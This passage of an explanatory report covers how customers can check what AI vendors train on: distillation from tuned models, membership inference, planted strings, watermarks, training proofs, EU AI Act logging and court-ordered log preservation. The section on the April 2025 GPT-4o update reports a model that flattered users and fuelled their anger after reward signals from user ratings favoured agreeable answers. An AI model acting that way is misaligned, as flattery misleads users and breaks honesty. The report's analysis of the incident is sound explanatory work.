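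The manufacturer may have to gather some of the data again. If its sensor supplier holds the vibration readings, another part of the Data Act entitles the manufacturer, as the user of a connected product, to get them free of charge. The supplier can refuse only in exceptional circumstances, if sharing the readings is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage by revealing trade secrets. According to Greenberg Traurig, the Council's draft would drop the requirement of exceptional circumstances and replace "highly likely" with "likely".

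### Copying the behaviour without the data

Sometimes the training data is gone, perhaps because a careful lawyer had it deleted, and only the tuned model remains. Guan, Ohene-Agyei and colleagues (2026), in *TuneShift-KD*, try to recover what fine-tuning added by questioning the model. Their method needs the tuned model, its base and five examples from the original data:

1. A general language model receives the five examples and writes 20 similar ones. The program keeps the questions and discards the answers.
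2. The tuned model and its base each answer every question.
3. A filter keeps the tuned model's answer if fine-tuning seems to have changed the response.
4. The kept questions and answers join the pool, from which the program draws five new examples, and the cycle repeats until the synthetic dataset is as large as the original.
5. The new model trains on that dataset.

The filter uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text. For an answer of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i, it is

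PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ)

If every token has a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. At 0.5 it is 2. The program scores both answers with the tuned model and keeps the pair if

PPL(tuned model's answer) < 1.5 ≤ PPL(base model's answer)

Suppose the question is why a pump is noisy. The tuned model answers that the shaft is at fault and gives that answer a perplexity of 1.25. The base model answers that the seal is at fault, and the tuned model gives that answer a perplexity of 2. The program keeps the question because the tuned model assigns a high probability to its own answer and a low one to the base model's. If both perplexities were low, the base model could probably already answer the question. If both were high, the tuned model probably hadn't learned the answer.

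Guan and colleagues justify the filter by calculating how much more probable, on average, the tuned model finds its own answers than the base's. Let p_F and p_B be the probabilities that the tuned model and the base give to possible answers, and let H stand for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The expected gap in log-probability is

H(p_B) − H(p_F) + KL(p_B ‖ p_F)

The first two terms give the uncertainty that fine-tuning removed. The last, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the base model's distribution of answers is from the tuned model's. On a question that fine-tuning didn't affect, the two models behave alike and the total is close to zero. The total detects changed behaviour whether or not it is correct, so a confident mistake would also pass the filter.

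The main tests moved learning from a smaller model to a larger one of the same family. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Models (billions of weights) | Tuned old model | New model before | New model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Llama 2, 7 to 13 | 19.5 | 27.9 | 30.1 |
| School mathematics | Gemma, 2 to 7 | 15.2 | 40.0 | 44.8 |
| Python programming | Llama 2, 7 to 13 | 28.2 | 36.9 | 40.2 |
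| Python programming | Gemma, 2 to 7 | 40.9 | 37.8 | 51.3 |
| Difficult reasoning | Llama 2, 7 to 13 | 42.0 | 38.0 | 44.9 |
| Difficult reasoning | Gemma, 2 to 7 | 31.0 | 38.2 | 45.1 |

With the filter, the new model improved every time. Without it, Gemma's score in mathematics fell to 36.7%, below where it had started. When an unrelated general model replaced the missing base model, the gain was 3.8 points instead of 4.8. This substitution would help a customer whose base model is no longer available, as long as the tuned model still runs.

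It is less clear how much specialised knowledge moved. In four of the six cases, the tuned old model scored lower than the new model did before any transfer, so it had little mathematics or programming to pass on. Part of what the new model learned may have been how to set out its answers. A further test with Qwen models supports this. The new model's mathematics score rose from 43.9% to 79.6%, but Qwen's developers had reported over 90% for a model of that size, so the low starting score probably reflected the form of its answers more than its ability.

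Specialised subjects are closer to the manufacturer's case. On legal questions, the gains were 15.6 points for Llama and 4.0 for Gemma, and on medical questions about two points for each. On MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, the gains were under one point. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the test, because its training questions contain few facts that help answer the others. Repair notes are partly like this, since what they record about one fault may not help with another. If none of the generated questions touched on a rare seal failure, the new model would not be trained on anything the old one had learned about it.

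Earlier methods have stricter requirements. Trans-LoRA trains an extra model on the original data to recognise suitable questions, so someone has to prepare for the move while the data still exists. LoRA-X converts the adapter's weights directly but needs two very similar models. TuneShift-KD had larger gains than Trans-LoRA on the three main tests, though not on a stricter version of the programming test, and the comparison relies on Trans-LoRA's published figures. Guan and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include an adapter trained afresh on the original data, so a customer can't use it to judge how much is lost in the move.

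The method could also be difficult to use on a hosted model, because the manufacturer would need the tuned model's probabilities for text the base model generated, and a vendor's service may return probabilities only for text its own model generates. Training on a closed model's answers may also breach the vendor's terms. GPT-4o generated the questions for the Llama and Gemma experiments, so those questions are themselves OpenAI outputs, although the Qwen models generated their own.

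The old vendor has none of these difficulties, because it holds both the adapter and the base model and can easily write five typical repair questions. If it copied the adapter's behaviour into its next shared model before erasing the file, it could return every record and delete the adapter on time, yet still sell what the adapter had learned to the manufacturer's rivals. A clause that forbids training on "customer data" might not cover questions that a program generated. The manufacturer should therefore also forbid the vendor to use the adapter, or any answer it produces, to train another model, and should make sure that this ban continues after the contract ends.

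## How can anyone check what a vendor trained on?

A vendor barred from training on the manufacturer's repair notes, or on its adapter's answers, does its training on computers the manufacturer never sees. Breaking the ban doesn't change the notes, so the manufacturer may notice only that a rival's diagnoses have improved, which could have many other causes. To learn more, it can have an auditor inspect the vendor's systems, test the finished model from outside, or have the vendor prove what it used during training.

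### Audits, certificates and retention settings

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a vendor that acts as a processor must give its customer the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and must allow audits and inspections. These duties cover only personal data, so the manufacturer needs a separate audit clause for vibration logs that contain none.

An auditor with good access can check which programs and employees opened the manufacturer's files and where copies went. The auditor can also go through the list of a model's training files and trace each one to its source. Neither check finds a copy that nobody recorded. An audit clause that mentions only security may not entitle the auditor to see training records, so the manufacturer should name those records in the clause and include every model the vendor has trained since it received the notes.

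Vendors usually prefer to send a report they already have. A common one, SOC 2, comes from an accounting firm. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses whether the vendor has designed suitable controls. For a Type 2 report, it also tests samples to see how the controls worked over several months. The vendor writes the list of controls. If the list doesn't include keeping customers' files out of training sets, the firm won't have tested that. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers a company's policies and procedures, so it doesn't establish what went into a particular model.

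Zero data retention reduces what a vendor could train on later, but the manufacturer can't see whether the vendor discards the data. It also doesn't cover repair notes that the vendor has to store in a search index, and it leaves investigators without logs. Keeping the logs in the manufacturer's own cloud account, as Anthropic's new arrangement for its most capable models allows, preserves them for investigators and lets the manufacturer record each time the vendor's software reads them. But the software still has to read the text, and the manufacturer can't track what happens to it afterward.

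### Does the model find the records familiar?

A model trained on a repair note usually gives the note's words a slightly higher probability than it otherwise would. Membership inference uses this difference to guess whether a record was in the training data. The tester calculates the model's loss on the record, which is low when the model gives the record's tokens a high probability, and compares it with the loss of models that didn't train on the record.

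*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the strongest tests of this kind, for which the researchers trained more than 4,000 models on web text. The paper measures success by AUC, the probability that the test gives a random training record a higher score than a random record from outside the training data. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With 128 comparison models and a single pass over the usual amount of data, AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size tested, up to a billion weights. For a model with 140 million weights, AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Of the 1,000 records that the test most confidently placed in one model's training data, 287 were not in that data.

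Few customers could run this test. According to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), auditors can usually query only one deployed model and have no way to train others for comparison.

Fine-tuned models reveal more about their training data, and the tester can compare them with their base model. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, split each text into short overlapping windows and count how many suggest that the text was in the training data. Averaging over the whole text works less well because a few words can dominate the average. Fine-tuning on pump records, for example, makes a word such as "bearing" more predictable in every note, whether or not that note was in the training data. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of outside records, the window method found 14.6% of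 the training records, averaged over eleven datasets, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier method.

Suppose the manufacturer tests 1,000 notes this way. About 146 should test positive if the vendor trained on them, and about 10 if it didn't. The estimate of 10 comes from laboratory models whose training data the researchers knew, so even 146 positives wouldn't prove that the vendor trained on the notes. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can measure the false positive rate for a commercial model, because that would require training it again without the notes.

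The obvious substitutes are biased. Notes written after the model's release can't have been in its training data, but they also mention newer pumps, so the model might give the older notes a higher probability even if it never trained on them. A model can also learn details of a text indirectly. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a developer removes every Harry Potter book from its training data. The model still gives the real text a higher probability than a version with a different hero's name, because it learned the name from reviews and fan pages. Repair notes that quote a public pump manual would cause the same problem.

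The manufacturer can avoid much of this by planning ahead. Before uploading its notes, it could toss a coin for each of several hundred and withhold those for which the coin lands tails. If the vendor's model later predicts the text of the uploaded notes better than that of the withheld ones, by more than chance would explain, the pump manual can't account for the difference, since both groups quote it about equally often.

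### Planting a random string

Holding back real notes makes the vendor's service slightly worse, so the manufacturer may prefer to add invented text. It could write 1,000 meaningless part numbers of the same form, draw one at random, put it into the notes and lock the other 999 away. Researchers call the planted text a canary. When the vendor releases a new shared model, the manufacturer ranks all 1,000 strings by how familiar the model finds them. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the model did not train on the planted string, then

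Pr(the planted string ranks r-th or better) ≤ r/N

where N is the number of strings. Whatever the model's preferences, only r strings can fill the top r places, and the draw was equally likely to pick any of the N. With N = 1,000 and r = 1, the planted string would come first by luck at most 0.1% of the time. For tenth place or better, the limit is 1%. The manufacturer doesn't need to know anything about the vendor's training data to calculate this.

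The rule holds only if the draw was random and the string could not have reached the model any other way. If a technician posted the part number on a public forum, the vendor could have collected it lawfully. The manufacturer should also deposit the list and the result of the draw with a notary before uploading anything, so that the vendor can't claim it picked a favourable string afterwards. It must also count its attempts, because if it tests 50 versions of a model and treats first place as proof each time, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 5%.

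Several weaker results can together be strong evidence. If the manufacturer plants five strings, each drawn from its own list of 1,000, and all five rank in the top 100 of their lists, the chance of this happening without training on the strings is at most (100/1,000)^5, or one in 100,000.

The test needs the model's probabilities for text that the manufacturer supplies, and many commercial services don't return them. It must also run through an account without access to the manufacturer's adapter or search index, because either may legitimately contain the string.

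A single copy of a string may also leave too little trace to detect. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) repeats each planted string a set number of times and removes the same number of ordinary examples to keep the dataset's size constant, so fifty strings with ten copies each would replace 500 examples. It keeps only strings whose endings have a perplexity between 28 and 110. Developers often delete duplicates before training, so the manufacturer could put each copy in a different note, though a filter that looks for repeated passages might still remove the string.

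### Marks that show up in answers

Some tests need only the model's answers. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, add invisible characters to documents in pairs, a cue and a reply. The auditor later sends the model the cue alone and checks whether it produces the reply. To limit false positives, the auditor compares the result with results for marks that it made in the same way but never used. With 40 marked documents, 4% of the total, the test detected training 96.7% of the time and produced no false positives. A vendor that looked for the invisible characters could remove them.

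A mark in the choice of words is harder to remove. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) uses a secret set of word pairs and checks whether the suspect model's text puts those words together more often than the original data did. Suppose 100 of 10,000 possible pairs are secret, and 500 of the 10,000 appear together unusually often. Chance alone would put about five secret pairs among the 500. The probability of finding 15 or more by chance is about one in 8,000. This calculation is valid for any model and training method, provided the choice of secret pairs did not influence the model.

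Customers may also want to know which kind of data a vendor used, because some contracts let vendors train on ratings but not on uploaded documents. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes a test for this. An auditor opens ordinary accounts, uploads documents containing a marker, asks questions that lead the system to retrieve them, and rates the answers by a hidden rule that depends on the marker. The marker enters the training data only if the vendor trains on the documents as well as the questions, answers and ratings. In that case, the model can learn to answer differently when the marker is present. The auditor doesn't need the vendor's cooperation, but should first read its terms, which may restrict testing. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, forbids customers to benchmark its service.

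A negative result on any of these tests doesn't prove that the vendor is innocent. *Leave No TRACE* (2025), which also relies on a watermark, treats such a result only as a failure to disprove the vendor's innocence. A negative result can still make training on the data much less likely. If the manufacturer puts the chance that the vendor trained on its notes at 10%, and a test that catches 96.7% of such cases comes back negative, the chance falls to about 0.4%. That figure assumes the vendor trained its model the way the researchers did. A vendor that had another model rewrite the notes first might well go undetected.

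### When several companies train a model together

Pump makers that don't want to pool their records could use federated learning. Each firm trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them and sends back the improved model. The server's operator then has a model it could sell for purposes the firms never agreed to.

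*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, October 2026) describes how contributors can recognise a model they helped train by training on watermarked text. Ordinary watermarks often fail because the server's filter against sabotage can discard contributors' changes to the model that look unusual. The paper's new method, CamoMark, keeps the marked words the same but adjusts the numbers that represent them inside the model until the resulting changes resemble other contributors' changes.

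In a test on a Qwen model with 3.3% of the data marked, CamoMark reached a p-value of 0.018, meaning that a model not trained on the marked text would produce a result at least this strong about once in 55 tests. That is weak evidence, because if 30 firms each tested an unrelated model at that level, there would be about a 42% chance of at least one false alarm. With 13.3% of the data marked, the p-value fell to 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is overwhelming evidence. In most settings, the mark also remained detectable after further training and after attempts to copy the model's behaviour into another model. But contributors have to run their own part of the training, so the manufacturer couldn't use CamoMark on notes that it simply uploads.

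A publisher might have a different complaint. Suppose it licensed a marked pump handbook to the firms for reading only, and a test shows that the joint model trained on it. The test doesn't identify the firm responsible, and the server may not know either, because many federated systems reveal only the sum of a group's changes. Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026), in *FedAttr*, published in May, find the firm by subtraction:

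1. The server requests the sum for a random group that includes the suspect, and the sum for a random group that doesn't.
2. It subtracts one from the other. Over many such pairs, the other firms' changes tend to cancel out, which leaves an estimate of the suspect's.
3. The publisher measures how much that estimate strengthens the mark in the shared model.
4. It combines the scores from several rounds of training.

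The third step has to measure an increase because the shared model already carries the mark from earlier rounds. Without this precaution, the test wrongly flagged more than 57% of innocent firms. With it, the method took at most five rounds to identify every firm that had used the marked text, and it flagged no others. The method added 6.3% to training time. But it assumes everyone follows the protocol, so it isn't designed to catch a firm that disguises its changes or a server that alters the sums.

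### Proving what went into training

An honest vendor can't use any of these tests to clear its name, but it could produce evidence during training. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the data that went into it. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, published in October 2025, apply this to adapters:

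1. Before training, the vendor computes a hash of every approved record and combines the hashes into one short code. It publishes this code with a hash of the base model and the training settings.
2. At each step, it proves that the records it used belong to the approved set and that it updated the adapter correctly.
3. It merges the proofs for all the steps into one.
4. The customer checks the final proof against the published codes.

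The final proof was about 4 megabytes and took less than a fifth of a second to check. The adapters did slightly worse than ordinary ones, with perplexity 2% to 3% higher, because the proofs rely on rounded numbers and approximations.

Producing the proofs takes the most computation. *VeriLoRA* (2025) also proves adapter training, on models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) list the computing requirements of older systems, including Kaizen, which proves full training of small image classifiers. They consider it impractical to prove every step of a large language model's training, and instead prove how well the finished model predicts text that an auditor chooses.

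| System | What one proof covers | Weights in the model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step of full training | 10 million | 882 seconds |
| *VeriLoRA* | One adapter step on a single example | 3 billion to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | One adapter step | Not given | 17 to 31 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's loss on 512 tokens | 1.1 billion to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds, plus a one-off commitment |

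The figures for adapters are hard to reconcile. The manufacturer's 50 million tokens of notes would fill about 24,400 examples of 2,048 tokens. With the batches of 64 that Akgül and colleagues used, one pass would take 382 steps, and proving it at 17 seconds per step would take less than two hours. At *VeriLoRA*'s fastest rate of 122 seconds per example, proving the same pass would take about five weeks. The slower estimate is safer for planning, because Akgül and colleagues don't name their base model and their reference list gets several authors' names wrong. Five weeks of computing might be acceptable for an adapter that diagnoses expensive pumps, but proving the training of a shared model on trillions of tokens is far from feasible.

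Even a valid proof shows only that one adapter came from one base model and a fixed set of records. It doesn't show what the base model had trained on earlier or whether the vendor used the notes for some other model. The approved set could also contain the notes in altered form. The manufacturer could ask to compare its notes' hashes with those in the set, but changing one character of a note gives it a completely different hash.

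*ZKPROV* (2025) shows only that an answer came from a model tied to an authorised dataset, without proving every step. That took 0.84 seconds in a small test. Secure hardware is another fast option, because a protected chip can sign a statement of which program it ran. It added 3% to 6% to the running time in tests by Akgül and colleagues. The signed statement confirms which program ran, but the customer still needs other evidence of what the program calculated and which records it used.

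The method of Liang and colleagues could solve the access problem for planted strings, though it doesn't prove which data a model trained on. The vendor would first publish a code that ties it to the model's weights. The manufacturer would then reveal its 1,000 strings, and the vendor would prove the model's loss on each one without disclosing the weights. The vendor has to publish the code first because, if it already knew the strings, it could train the model to treat them all alike. For a model with about a billion weights, each proof would take up to 59 seconds, so all 1,000 would take up to about 16 hours. These times are estimates, because the researchers added up separately measured parts of the calculation and didn't time a complete proof.

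### Data that only one model can use

Preventing unauthorised use would make some of this checking unnecessary. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) alters data so that one authorised model can still use it and others can't. It looks for changes that the authorised model's first layer ignores. Suppose that layer adds two numbers. It gives 7 for the input (3, 4) and also for (8, −1), which is the same input with 5 added to the first number and subtracted from the second. A model that subtracts the second number from the first would get −1 from the original and 9 from the altered version.

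The first layer of a real model has thousands of inputs, so it has many such directions. On a standard test with photographs, the authorised model's accuracy barely changed, from 80.3% to 80.2%, while the other models fell to about 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. Attempts to restore the pictures, or to retrain other models on the pictures, also failed.

The manufacturer could use this for photographs of worn seals. Repair notes are harder. The method changes the numbers that represent words inside the model, so the vendor would have to accept those numbers instead of text. Whoever alters the data also needs the authorised model's first-layer weights, which a developer may refuse to share. The protection works mainly against outsiders, so the manufacturer still needs the contractual ban on training with the authorised model's answers.

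### Choosing a method

| Method | What the vendor must disclose | What it can establish | Can it prove that training didn't happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Training records and access to systems | What the inspected systems did | Only as far as the records are complete |
| Certification report | A description of its controls | That certain controls or procedures exist | No |
| Zero retention | Its retention settings | Little, unless someone checks the deletion | No |
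| Membership inference | Probabilities for each token | That the model finds the records familiar | No |
| Planted strings | Probabilities for the supplied strings | Training, with a known risk of error | No |
| Watermarked data | Only answers, in some designs | Training, with a known risk of error | No |
| Proof of fine-tuning | Codes for the data and base model, and the settings | Which approved set an adapter came from | Yes, for that adapter's own training |
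| Altered data | First-layer weights | That other models can't readily use the data | No |

For an adapter, the manufacturer can ask for a proof of fine-tuning if it is willing to pay for the computing. For a shared model, planted strings give the best evidence at a reasonable cost, but the manufacturer has to plant them before its first upload, because it can't add them to files the vendor already holds. The contract should allow the test and require the vendor to report the probabilities that each new version assigns to the strings. If an escrow agent keeps sealed copies of the vendor's models, the agent could calculate the probabilities instead, including for versions the vendor has withdrawn.

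## Who answers for a model that changes in use, and who holds the records?

Planted strings and similar tests can show that a vendor trained on particular data, but explaining why a model's behaviour changed takes other records. ChatGPT's behaviour changed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind it. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after starting the release.

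### What OpenAI needed to find the cause

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a stage of training in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

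Some invented scores illustrate the problem. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a share s of the total score, the totals are

Honest: 0.8(1 − s) + 0.4s = 0.8 − 0.4s

Flattering: 0.5(1 − s) + 0.9s = 0.5 + 0.4s

Training rewards flattery once the share s exceeds 0.375, so it rewards honesty at a share of 0.3 but flattery at 0.4. An investigator who had every rating but didn't know the share couldn't tell which the model had learned.

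Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

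To explain all this, OpenAI needed the list of reward signals, the separate test results for each change, the ratings from the trial, the testers' comments and the earlier model, all of which it held. Users had their own chats, which showed the flattery but not its cause. OpenAI admits that its release notes contained too little about what it had changed.

OpenAI's explanation also changed as it investigated further. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later it attributed the problem to a combination of changes, and described that explanation as an early assessment. The later account is candid about a bad decision, but nobody outside the company can check it. A business harmed by the update would have had to rely on OpenAI, the company responsible, to explain what went wrong.

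OpenAI promised to announce even subtle model updates and to describe their known limitations. Such announcements help when a model changes every few months, but when a vendor retrains several times a day, as Cursor can, customers need a record of the exact version that produced each answer.

### What the EU will require companies to log

Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system is the company, usually the vendor, that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers of high-risk systems must build them to record events automatically, so that people can identify dangerous situations and monitor how the system works. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly privacy law, provides otherwise.

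These duties would help an investigator less than they seem to. The act specifies log fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. For other systems, a company could argue that it complied without storing the full prompt or the passages the system retrieved. The six-month minimum is also short. If a bad repair instruction in March led to a breakdown in November, a company that kept its logs only that long would already have deleted the relevant one.

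Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, including a description of relevant changes to the system. In systems that keep learning, they must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. After a serious incident, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would especially affect a vendor that, like OpenAI, moved first to replace the faulty version quickly. The vendor can still replace it, but should save the old version first.

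None of the logging duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026. Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists recruitment and credit scoring systems among the stand-alone ones. The rules for general-purpose models stayed in place, and ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports that the AI Office's full enforcement role kept its start date of 2 August 2026.

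Even after those dates, an assistant that advises technicians on ordinary pumps would probably not be high-risk. The manufacturer would then need a contract to get what the act requires for high-risk systems.

### When a customer becomes a provider

A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The manufacturer could do the last of these without changing any of the model's weights, for example by using the repair assistant to evaluate its technicians' performance, a purpose on the act's high-risk list. The original provider would then have to cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

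A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in its first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined and documented them in advance. A vendor could therefore plan for regular training on ratings and avoid a new assessment after each update. But if the training made the system drop safety warnings, the vendor would struggle to argue that it had planned for that change.

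A separate rule covers general-purpose models, such as the base model under the manufacturer's adapter. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider of it only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The company's duties then cover only the modification.

The manufacturer is nowhere near this limit. If the developer trained the 70-billion-weight base model on 15 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb used earlier gives

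6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning on 50 million tokens of repair notes takes 2.1 × 10¹⁹, or 100,000 times less. If the manufacturer couldn't find out or estimate the developer's figure, a fixed limit of about 3.3 × 10²² would apply instead under the guidelines for a model of this class, which is about 1,600 times what the fine-tuning used.

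The limit spares thousands of small firms from documenting models they barely changed. But it is a poor guide to who caused a failure, because a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. An adapter trained overnight could make a model leave out a safety step, and that training would still be far below the one-third limit.

### What supervisors expect of banks that use vendors' models

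Banks have long relied on models they didn't build, for example to decide who gets a loan. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. They still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand the model's design, the data behind it and its performance, and to have someone inside or outside the bank validate it. The bank should keep comparing the model's outputs with what happens. If it customises the model, it should document and justify the adjustments.

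Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which acts on its own, because both are new and changing fast. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says a request for information on how banks use these kinds of AI will follow.

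In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a separate, also nonbinding, framework for such systems. It calls them "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order that covers what the government previously called AI. The OCC (2026) suggests basing controls more on the consequences of a failure than on how sophisticated the system is, since a simple agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may need to govern the data a system creates, including prompts, outputs, embeddings, logs and feedback. How often the bank reviews a system may depend on how much it relies on models that a third party continuously updates.

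Examiners' questions can still put pressure on banks. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have had a common set of questions and document requests to use since September. Banks pass such questions on to their vendors, who don't always answer. The Consumer Bankers Association (2026) and other trade groups want supervisors to take account of banks' bargaining power and to clarify how far a bank must supervise its suppliers' suppliers. That request is fair because a small bank can't force a developer to reveal how it trained a model, though the bank can refuse to use that model where a mistake would be serious.

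The manufacturer can copy the banks' most useful habit, comparing outputs with outcomes, without the vendor's help. After each update, it could run its 200 past faults through the assistant and have an experienced technician check the answers for missing safety steps. The technician's review matters because OpenAI's tests missed flattery, which they weren't designed to measure. But the manufacturer has to know when an update is coming. *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question* (Walter, 2026) advises customers to negotiate notice of material changes and a period in which they can keep using the old version.

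### Deleting chats or keeping them as evidence

Keeping records for investigators conflicts with promises to delete them, as OpenAI's users discovered in 2025. The New York Times had sued the company in December 2023 for training on its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of chats that users had deleted. The publishers suing OpenAI argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

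The order covered consumer accounts and many business customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero retention. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025 after the two sides reached an agreement, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* objects that the order affected users who had nothing to do with the case. That is true of nearly all the affected users. Preserving a chat doesn't give the other side access to it, but a stored chat can leak, or a litigant in another case can demand it.

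The later dispute was about disclosure. The publishers first asked for 1.4 billion conversations and eventually reduced the request to 20 million. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the 20 million on 7 November 2025 and refused to reconsider on 2 December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). She relied on the removal of identifying details and on a protective order limiting what the publishers could do with the logs. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January, finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. OpenAI has complied.

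OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work, but Wang rejected this, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A large, complete sample is better for measuring how often copying occurs, especially if it is rare. If one chat in 10,000 reproduced a protected article, 20 million chats would contain about 2,000 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within about 5%. A sample of 20,000 would contain about two on average, with a 14% chance of containing none. If OpenAI did the searching, the publishers would also have to trust it to recognise every close paraphrase.

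The case for saving everyone's deleted chats is weaker. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew the 20 million logs at random from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample therefore contains no chats from the months when the preservation order was in force, so the order, the measure that worried users most, seems to have added little to it. In March 2026 Wang ordered the disclosure of another 88 million logs from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Later logs couldn't show how the system had behaved without the filter, just as logs from May 2025 couldn't show how flattering GPT-4o had been in late April.

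Removing names from logs does little to protect a business whose secrets are in the readings. If a rival sued the vendor and a court ordered it to disclose customers' logs, the manufacturer should ask the court to let only outside lawyers and experts see them. Better still, a neutral expert could search the logs on the vendor's machines and report only how many answers contained the fault.

A court can also limit a preservation order to the affected product, model version and period, which protects most of what an investigator needs without suspending every user's right to delete. But no order can preserve a log that the vendor never kept, so customers with zero-retention agreements need to keep their own logs.

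### A dangerous instruction after an update

Suppose the vendor updates the manufacturer's repair assistant on 4 May 2027. The update retrains the shared model beneath the manufacturer's adapter, using ratings from many customers' technicians. In the same week, the manufacturer uploads a new edition of its repair handbook. On 6 May, Meier asks how to replace a seal on pump 4471. The assistant tells him to loosen the casing bolts without telling him to release the pressure first, and hot water scalds him.

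An investigator would need the following records.

| Record | What it could reveal | Who probably holds it | How the manufacturer could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meier's question and the answer | Whether the assistant left out the step | Vendor or its cloud company | Contract, or an export under the Data Act |
| Model version | How the updated model behaves on a rerun | Vendor or developer, or an escrow agent with a sealed copy | Escrow terms or a court order |
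| Adapter | Whether it still suits the updated model | Vendor, unless the manufacturer downloaded it | Contract; the Data Act may not cover it |
| System prompt and settings | Whether someone told the assistant to be brief | Each company holds its own part | Contract or a court order for the vendor's part |
| Retrieved passages | What the assistant read before answering | Vendor, if it logged them; the manufacturer has both handbooks | Contract, or an export under the Data Act |
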